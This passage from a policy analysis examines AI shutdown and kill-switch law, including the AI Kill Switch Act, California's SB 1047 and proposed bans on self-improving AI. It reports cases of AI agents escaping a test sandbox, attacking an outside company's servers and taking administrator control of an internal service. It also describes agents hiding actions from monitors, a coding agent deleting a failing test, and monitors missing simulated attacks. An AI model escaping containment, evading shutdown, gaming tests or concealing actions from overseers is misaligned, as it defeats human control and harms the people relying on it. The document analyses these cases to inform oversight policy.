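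- **Technical affordances:** what can someone interrupt, at which point, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- **Interruption authority:** who may stop what, and who may object?
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest one?

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. Anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the stop button, and pressing it is usually safe. But when an escalator near Boston trapped a man in February 2026, riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. The questions are harder to answer for a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause a toxic release, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. Stopping a train affects the trains behind it, so a passenger who pulls the alarm between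 stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

AI agents can combine all these difficulties. Their work is spread across a model, the program that runs it, outside tools and several companies' computers, so stopping one part may leave the rest running. Unlike a train, an agent may also work around an attempt to stop it.

### Applying the four questions

Anthropic had no technical means of cutting off only foreign nationals, so it complied with an order aimed at them by cutting off every user, including the American organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on nationality.

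A research laboratory would have a similar sorting problem. Suppose a regulator ordered a halt to agents designing a new model. If those agents shared accounts and computers with agents doing safety tests or routine maintenance, the developer might have to stop them all unless it had already built controls to stop them separately. The June case was also technically simple, because Anthropic controlled access to its own models and the models weren't resisting. In July, by contrast, OpenAI took days to find and stop every copy of its model.

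The government acted through the Commerce Department but never published the directive or stated its legal basis. Executive Order 14,409 assigns security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead, and Perez notes that none of the five was involved. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, without any order, and began with partners the government had approved. The request to OpenAI makes it harder to explain the episode purely as hostility towards Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

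Export controls are a poor tool for stopping research because they regulate who gets a technology, not what it does. Many of Anthropic's foreign-born staff needed the models for their work, and Axios reports that the effects inside the company were immediate. Losing access could slow research considerably, since staff had reported being more productive with an earlier Mythos model. But the directive restricted access by citizenship, which has little to do with how dangerous a person's work is. As Anthropic describes it, the directive would not have prevented an American employee from running thousands of research agents on the same models.

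No written rule specified how serious a flaw had to be before the government could act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The June flaw would score low on added capability if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would give the government and the companies a common standard for judging severity, but the companies subject to it are writing the first draft. It also wouldn't help with automated research, where the government would more likely act in response to an escape or a measured jump in the pace of progress.

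Officials in an emergency often have to act on incomplete evidence. Perez's best comparison is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded in March 2019, within days of a second fatal crash and before investigators had determined the cause. Unlike the Commerce Department, the aviation agency used a specific statutory power and published its order. Publishing a working bypass of an AI system would help attackers, so it is reasonable to withhold the details from the public, but that is a weak reason to withhold them from the company that has to fix the problem.

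Perez thinks the dispute is mainly about whose findings count. Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June, a report from Amazon's researchers carried more weight than that testing. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that these researchers had been stress-testing the new model. The Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later examined both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

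A research model would be harder to judge in this respect than Fable 5, which Amazon could test because Anthropic had released it. If a developer uses a model only internally, no investor, customer or independent researcher can test it without the developer's permission, and the authority may have to rely on information from the company it is considering stopping.

### Conditions for restarting

Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, but they published no criteria for deciding when it had done so. When Mythos 5 became partly available again, Wingrove and Metz reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had needed to do. By the end of June, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

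Anthropic also announced broader commitments to give the government earlier access to some future models, share information about safeguards faster, and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic presented the rest as its own proposals. But a company can't easily refuse requests while its main product is switched off. Written restart conditions would protect the company from demands unrelated to the original danger, and would protect the public from an authority that ends the shutdown early because it has become expensive.

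Perez gives the June episode some credit because access returned in steps after a repair and a test, a sequence that AI laws almost entirely omit. That seems a little generous, because outsiders could not see what standard the repair had to meet. The 737 MAX, by contrast, returned to service 20 months after its grounding, and only after the aviation agency had published the corrections that every aircraft needed.

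Perez proposes that any emergency order state its reasons and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that the order is necessary. The order should also specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them, and the company should get a prompt review. These rules would matter a great deal for research because a laboratory can't plan around an open-ended halt, and its rivals may keep working in the meantime.

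### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also tried to measure how unusual a stop is, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version, Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements personally or by rules chosen before all of them had been resolved. After excluding 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, Perez had 1,213 left.

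In 972 of them, or about 80%, there was no stop. (Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count.) The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---:|
| The company or another private institution | 76 |
| A regulator or other executive authority | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

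A built-in cutoff, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch, was therefore the rarest kind of stop.

The 80% figure describes the database reasonably well, since it was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. But it doesn't show that 80% of all dangerous AI systems go unstopped, because the database contains only reported incidents and is unlikely to include systems that were quietly stopped before they did harm. The coding is also imperfect. In 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez chose 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed the coding of five.

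Perez's finding about what prevented a stop is less secure. In 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was possible but something necessary was missing. Perez attributes 506 of these gaps to missing legal or institutional authority and 126 to missing technology. However, the coding rules automatically treated deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as legal gaps, and that rule is cited in both models' output for 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice.

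The pattern is reversed for systems that act with little supervision, where the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. The study therefore provides very little evidence about AI agents that do research inside a company, whose failures seldom reach a public database anyway.

### What existing laws require

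Perez also surveyed forty AI-governance instruments, a mix of laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which lowers the proportion. Several of the seven cover only stopping a service or one customer's use of it. Three provide a way to stop an AI system in operation: the EU act, the older of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law.

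The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt the systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. An organisation using such a system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. No public authority may use the stop procedure, and the act does not define a safe state. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But that power concerns a model's availability on the market, so it is hard to apply to a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

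Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closer to a public power over research. The head of any central government agency may ask those who develop or use the technology to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. Because the act names developers, its wording could cover work inside a laboratory. However, the threshold is high, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably not meet it. The act also creates no dedicated body to use the power, and the minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function.

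Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. None of the forty instruments specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. Three weeks after Fable 5 returned, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, the first US proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

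## The AI Kill Switch Act and California's earlier shutdown bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which officials had to rely on an export law (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). On a close reading, the bill fits neither incident well.

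Part of the reason is that the sponsors wrote the bill before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out. The draft that Lieu's office posted is dated 13 July, and the sponsors later added the breach to their case for the bill.

### Which companies and models it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A "covered entity" has to meet three conditions at once:

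- It operates such technology, or a system that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says the first condition goes further than most state laws because it includes companies that build on someone else's frontier model. But Bhargava expects the revenue condition to leave very few companies covered.

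If "such technology" in that condition means one particular model, a model released this year would not count towards the $500 million until next January at the earliest, because it had no revenue last year. Fable 5, for example, had no revenue in 2025. The sponsors presumably mean all of a company's frontier models combined, but the wording is ambiguous.

The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. It would also not cover a start-up that trained a very capable model purely for its own research and sold no access to it, because the start-up would not meet the second and third conditions. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary could probably use these updates to cover a developer that keeps its best model in-house, but not the exempt group.

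### What companies would have to be able to do

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects computer networks. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring every covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs;
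- cut off users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors also advertise a graduated response, from slowing a system down to switching it off, but the act only requires the Secretary to *consider* mandating one. The possible steps start with throttling the system's speed, its users' access or its share of computing power, followed by disabling a particular capability, suspending the system, or shutting it down. Another option is to move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. A final rule could leave out the intermediate steps and still comply with the act. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these aren't due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rules.

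Graduated controls already exist for ordinary agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. MuleSoft promises that this works even if the agent tries to evade it, which is a strong claim about agents like the ones in July.

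### The emergency order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
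- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing safety restrictions without authorisation and gaining access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm. Under a literal reading, a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug has pursued an unintended goal, and if it hides this from a monitor, it has also concealed an action. Companies would have to constantly report such behavior, and the Secretary would nearly always have grounds for some order. CyberScoop published a critique that CISA would get far too much discretion over what counts as a frontier risk, and on this point the critique seems right. The main limit is that the action ordered must be proportionate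 to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

The power is also narrower than its supporters suggest, because an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe, but that standard appears only in the optional graduated framework. An emergency order could not have been used for the June withdrawal of Fable 5. Amazon had found a way for people to get round the model's safeguards, but on the public evidence the model had not escaped anyone's control, hidden anything or caused any damage. The sponsors complain that officials had to use export law in June, but officials would have had to do the same under H.R. 9917.

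After receiving an order, the company must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its automatic operating records), notify operators and users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. This requirement is valuable because in July, OpenAI's staff reported that every workload was down and found another version running six days later. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the action ordered, but the bill sets no deadline. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws.

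A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit within 60 days of the order. The Fable 5 withdrawal lasted 19 days, so a similar order could easily end before the court ruled, unless the judges suspended it first.

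After notice and a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's rules, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. A company that just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the higher fine would ruin it. A company with a hundred times that revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay. The Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal court, and this is probably the more serious threat to a company of that size.

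The penalties also have a loophole, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a faulty reporting system, but the clause covers the whole act, including emergency orders. OpenAI needed ten days from its own alert in July to find the last running version of its model. A company that took as long to obey an emergency order could claim a technical defect and might pay no penalty.

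### Would it have applied in July?

OpenAI would qualify as a covered entity because it sells access to frontier models on a very large scale. For the same reason, the academic exemption wouldn't apply to it, even for models it uses only in research.

It is less clear whether the act would cover the main model in the incident, an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would exclude the prototype. But the bill applies the availability condition to the company, not to each of its systems. Once a company qualifies through any product, it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the bill defines covered technology only by the cost of computing. An internal research model that cost more than $100 million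 would therefore be included. This wider reading fits the definitions better, but the sponsors' announcement refers to deployed models, so a court could adopt either reading.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger obstacle. A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. OpenAI's agents were in a structured cybersecurity test. On the plainest reading, that means there was no covered incident, so there was nothing to report and no power to issue an order.

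A government lawyer could reply that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The weak point in this reply is the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. The agents were also still working on their test tasks while they attacked.

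Even if the exclusion did not apply, the breach would have to be one of the four kinds of incident. Nothing public suggests damage close to $100 million. Whether it was a loss of control depends on whether the agents pursued an unintended goal or used unintended means to pursue the intended one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, takes the second view in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026): the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". But the agents also took administrator-level control of one of OpenAI's internal services, which looks a lot like the bill's example of altering operational rules without authorisation.

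The bill fits OpenAI's early warnings in May better than it fits the breach. Agents were then reaching the internet during ordinary training runs, which aren't structured tests. Under the bill, a company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so OpenAI might have owed Homeland Security a report by mid-June, about a month before the breach. OpenAI could have disputed whose awareness counts, since the team that noticed had not told the leaders who later handled the response. If the 15 days had started only on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the public announcement. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven days, according to an opinion piece on Lieu's website (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch*, 2026).

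The drafting problem looks easy to fix. The exclusion could protect only conduct that stays inside the approved test environment. If a model attacked its sandbox as instructed, that would then count as an incident only if the model got out.

### Training runs and restarts

The bill does not mention training, but an order to stop inference could stop reinforcement learning as well as research agents. Agents work by inference, and reinforcement learning depends on it because the model has to produce attempts before anyone can score them. The order would not stop pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of data.

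The Secretary could try to stop pretraining anyway, since the four listed actions are only examples of what an order may include. The developer would answer that a half-trained model isn't yet a system developed with $100 million of computing. An order against one model would also leave the company free to continue the same research with another model or with human researchers.

H.R. 9917 also contains no rule for ending an order. It sets no expiry date or restart conditions and does not assign anyone to certify a repair, all protections that Perez recommends for emergency orders. The 48 hours for requesting reconsideration would usually run out before a company had repaired anything. After that, the company could only go to court or hope that the Secretary lifted the order.

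### What California tried in 2024

California's legislature had passed a shutdown requirement two years earlier in Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It defined "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives, such as copies and modified versions, as long as the developer controlled them. Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

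| | H.R. 9917 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown covers training? | Not explicitly | Yes |
| Who can require a shutdown? | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, if the state attorney general sues |
| Incidents during testing | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Duty on data-centre operators | None as such | Must be able to shut down a customer's models and training |
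| Main penalty | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day under the emergency provisions | Up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then up to 30% for later violations |

SB 1047 came much closer to addressing automated research, even though hardly anyone was automating research in 2024. It would have required a developer's written safety protocol to explain how the developer's tests addressed the possibility that a model could be used to create another covered model in a dangerous way. The developer would also have had to assess a model before using it for anything except training and evaluating that same model. Using a finished model to develop its successor would therefore have required a risk assessment, even if no customer ever used the finished model.

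Under California's bill, the developer decided when to shut down, but had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. No official could order a shutdown directly. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, which is slower than an order from a cabinet secretary but harder to abuse.

OpenAI and many people in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, according to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether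 or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He did not mention the shutdown duty. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

His objection also applies to H.R. 9917, which uses the same $100 million figure and adds a revenue test. The objection is weaker for automated research than for AI in general. The agents that broke out in July ran on some of the most capable models, and developers have good reason to use their best models for research. But the objection will get stronger if developers learn to build equally capable models for much less money. Both bills provide for annual updates to their definitions, which partly addresses this problem.

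### Should officials have this power?

The best argument for a statute is that the government has already acted without one. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the June directive had a plausible basis in export law but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Rozenshtein argued that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should provide real standards and a defined process. A few days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly called for the government to be able to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

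Supporters also point out that no US law requires a developer to be able to turn its systems off. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring this ability. That is support for the first half of the bill, but it doesn't show that voters want a cabinet secretary to decide when companies must use that ability.

Thierer considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use the act quickly enough to deal with an intrusion. The events of July support his view. The agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, and OpenAI took another week to realise that they had. OpenAI's new internal rule gives responders 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false, and a process that involves three senior officials is unlikely to be that fast. Neither companies nor the government can respond to an attack before someone detects it. Axios reports that when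 Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitors ten times each, the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. A federal order would be most useful later, when a company refuses to stop, wants to restart too early or can't account for all its copies. In the first hours, the duty to build and maintain the controls matters much more than the power to order their use.

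Thierer warns that a mandatory switch over a communications technology would be extraordinarily dangerous in the wrong hands, and raises free-speech concerns. Lawmakers abandoned an "internet kill switch", first proposed in 2010, partly because of such concerns. Recent events give the worry some basis. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated. Under H.R. 9917, an official would at least have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order before judges. But the bill defines loss of control so loosely that a hostile official could find an incident at almost any developer. A tighter definition and an automatic expiry date would remove much of this danger without making the power slower to use.

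Hospitals, banks and utilities may come to depend on a model that the government suddenly turns off. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* raises this concern for businesses. The bill requires the Secretary to consider critical infrastructure when writing the rules but not when issuing an order, which need only be proportionate to the incident. SB 1047 was better here because it required developers to take such disruption into account when carrying out a shutdown. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists in the Washington Examiner, goes further and argues that the switch itself would create new dangers for infrastructure. An attacker who gained control of the switch could do great damage. But the added risk is probably small, because H.R. 9917 leaves the controls with the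 company and gives the government no remote access, and Anthropic could already switch off its models for everyone within hours in June.

The disruption argument is also much weaker for research. A developer that stops an internal model loses time and money, but no hospital goes offline. A shutdown power is therefore easiest to justify for internal research models, which H.R. 9917 covers least clearly.

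A developer can't switch off a model that someone has stolen or downloaded. SB 1047 therefore limited full shutdown to copies under the developer's control. It also required data-centre operators to be able to cut off a customer's models, which might have stopped a stolen copy on rented machines. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent duty, and it may not cover a company that only publishes its weights for download, since such a company offers no hosted service. An American order also can't bind a developer in China, so Thierer thinks the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more drastic remedy, which was to make advanced chips that run only with a valid licence. That could reach copies anywhere, but only if every country with access to such chips agreed to build in the mechanism.

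Foreign customers have the opposite worry, that Washington could use shutdown powers against them too easily. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to counter talk of an American "kill switch", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A published law with a right of appeal might reassure those customers more than an unpublished directive did, though it would also confirm that the power exists.

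### Where the bill stands

At the end of November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill lapses and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill may have better prospects in the new Congress. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. President Trump could still veto the bill. He has spoken approvingly of having some way to stop dangerous robots but has not committed to supporting this bill.

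The AI Kill Switch Act also competes with the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, which focuses on transparency, audits and incident reporting. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties in those areas. Lieu says he would reject any federal standard that prevents states from setting stricter rules. He is drafting a separate bill that would set minimum requirements for testing, auditing and disclosure and let states go further.

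## Bills to ban self-improving AI until safeguards exist

The AI Kill Switch Act would let automated research run until something went wrong, but two other proposals from September 2026 would forbid some of it in advance. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wants to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to permanently ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most mental work) and pause advanced AI development in the meantime.

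### Khanna's conditional ban

Khanna announced the Human Control Over AI Act on 28 September by sharing a summary with CNBC. Only a summary is public, with no bill number or text, so the details could still change.

Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that the ban would cover models that recursively self-improve or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. It would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. Each developer would therefore still need permission after the guardrails were in place, so the ban would in practice become a licensing system.

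A new federal agency would write the safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and regulate the advanced chips that developers use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency, whereas today's embedded evaluators depend on a company's invitation. The agency would also set standards for sealed test environments, air gaps and kill switches. The summary doesn't describe these standards, although details such as who could restart a test mattered a great deal in July.

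The bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and on anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. These penalties need an exception for testing, because they could otherwise criminalise the staff who measure the danger. OpenAI, for instance, switched off some safeguards for the July tests. But a broad exception could repeat the testing loophole in H.R. 9917.

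Khanna says the bill draws on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rather than on requests from AI executives. He defines self-improvement more narrowly than many people in the field do. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he describes it as AI that trains itself instead of being trained by humans, and adds that nobody can build this yet. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned that AI was already improving itself rapidly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). The statements are compatible because Amodei was describing AI that speeds up human researchers. But under Khanna's definition, the ban would not stop anything developers do today.

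### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a published text. Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence during September. An early one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some of today's models would arguably qualify. The press release for the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to outperform people across most domains. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity.

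The bill's second ban matters more for AI research. It covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such characteristics and that any one of them triggers the ban. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to deceive people or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. The bill therefore clearly covers a research model that never leaves the company, while it is unclear whether H.R. 9917 does.

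The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Under a literal reading, this would also block safety repairs, such as the alignment training OpenAI introduced after the July breach. After the pause, companies would submit plans to the department before developing a system and would need its approval before releasing one.

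Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill's summary calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means dissolving the company and cancelling its charter. A Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds that the government could seize the company's assets and bar employees without decision-making roles from the industry for ten years. To convict, prosecutors would have to prove only recklessness, not intent to build a forbidden system.

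### Where assistance becomes self-improvement

A ban has to distinguish AI that helps people build a model from AI that builds its own successor, because AI already writes most of the code at leading developers.

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in early 2026, is a useful test case because the company credited the model with helping to create itself. Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, quotes OpenAI's account in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for this release, track patterns during training and propose fixes, but people still ran the project. Suppose that for a later model, agents choose the experiments, write and check the code, and repair the training run, while one manager approves each run before it starts. Three possible rules, and the wording of the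 two proposals, would treat these cases as follows:

| Rule | GPT-5.3-Codex | The imagined later model |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each training run | Allowed | Allowed |
| People must review at least half of the work | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Progress may be at most twice as fast as before | Probably allowed | Depends on the speed of progress |
| Sanders and Casar: no capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Probably banned | Banned |
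| Khanna: no AI that trains itself without people | Allowed | Unclear |

**Requiring approval of each run** suits a criminal law because staff can tell beforehand whether they are complying. It would catch agents that start training runs without permission. But it permits almost complete automation as long as somebody signs a form, which is also a weakness of the 2024 red line. If every small experiment needs a signature, the manager will stop reading the requests, but if only large runs need one, agents can do most of their research below the size limit.

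**Share of work without review.** A limit on unreviewed work comes closer to addressing the main worry, that people will stop understanding how their systems are made. But the result depends on how a regulator counts. Anthropic's figures for the share of code Claude writes (over 80%) and the share of tasks it leads (26%) differ widely, and neither measures review. DeepMind's figure for the share of code changes that staff delegate entirely to agents (11.9% in September) is more relevant. A company near the limit could comply by having engineers approve hundreds of changes a day without reading them. A percentage also treats all work alike, although one unreviewed change to a model's training goals may matter more than a thousand changes to its test software.

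**Rate of capability gain.** A speed limit targets the intelligence explosion itself and would permit full automation if progress stayed slow, but choosing a baseline is difficult. Ball estimates that new models arrived every six to nine months until developers learned to build reasoning models, and every three to four months afterward. If release dates are a rough measure of progress, the pace had already about doubled, and automated research wasn't the cause. If the baseline is the recent pace, the rule would take effect once new models arrived more often than every six to eight weeks. Even Ball's most cautious forecast for automated research, a new model every one to two months, could break the rule.

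Measurements of speed also come late and differ between companies. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. That would put Anthropic at the limit, while DeepMind, which found no significant acceleration, could continue. It would be unfair to imprison an engineer because a statistical estimate published months later came out at 2.1 instead of 1.9. A speed limit makes much more sense as a trigger for an audit or a pause.

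The Sanders and Casar wording has a different problem, which is that it bans models based on what they are able to do. A model that could automate AI research would be illegal even if its owner used it only to write tax software. Reason points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw products already on sale. The bill also bans possession, so it could apply to businesses that have downloaded such a model. In the same press release, Casar describes the target as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", which is much narrower than the bill's text.

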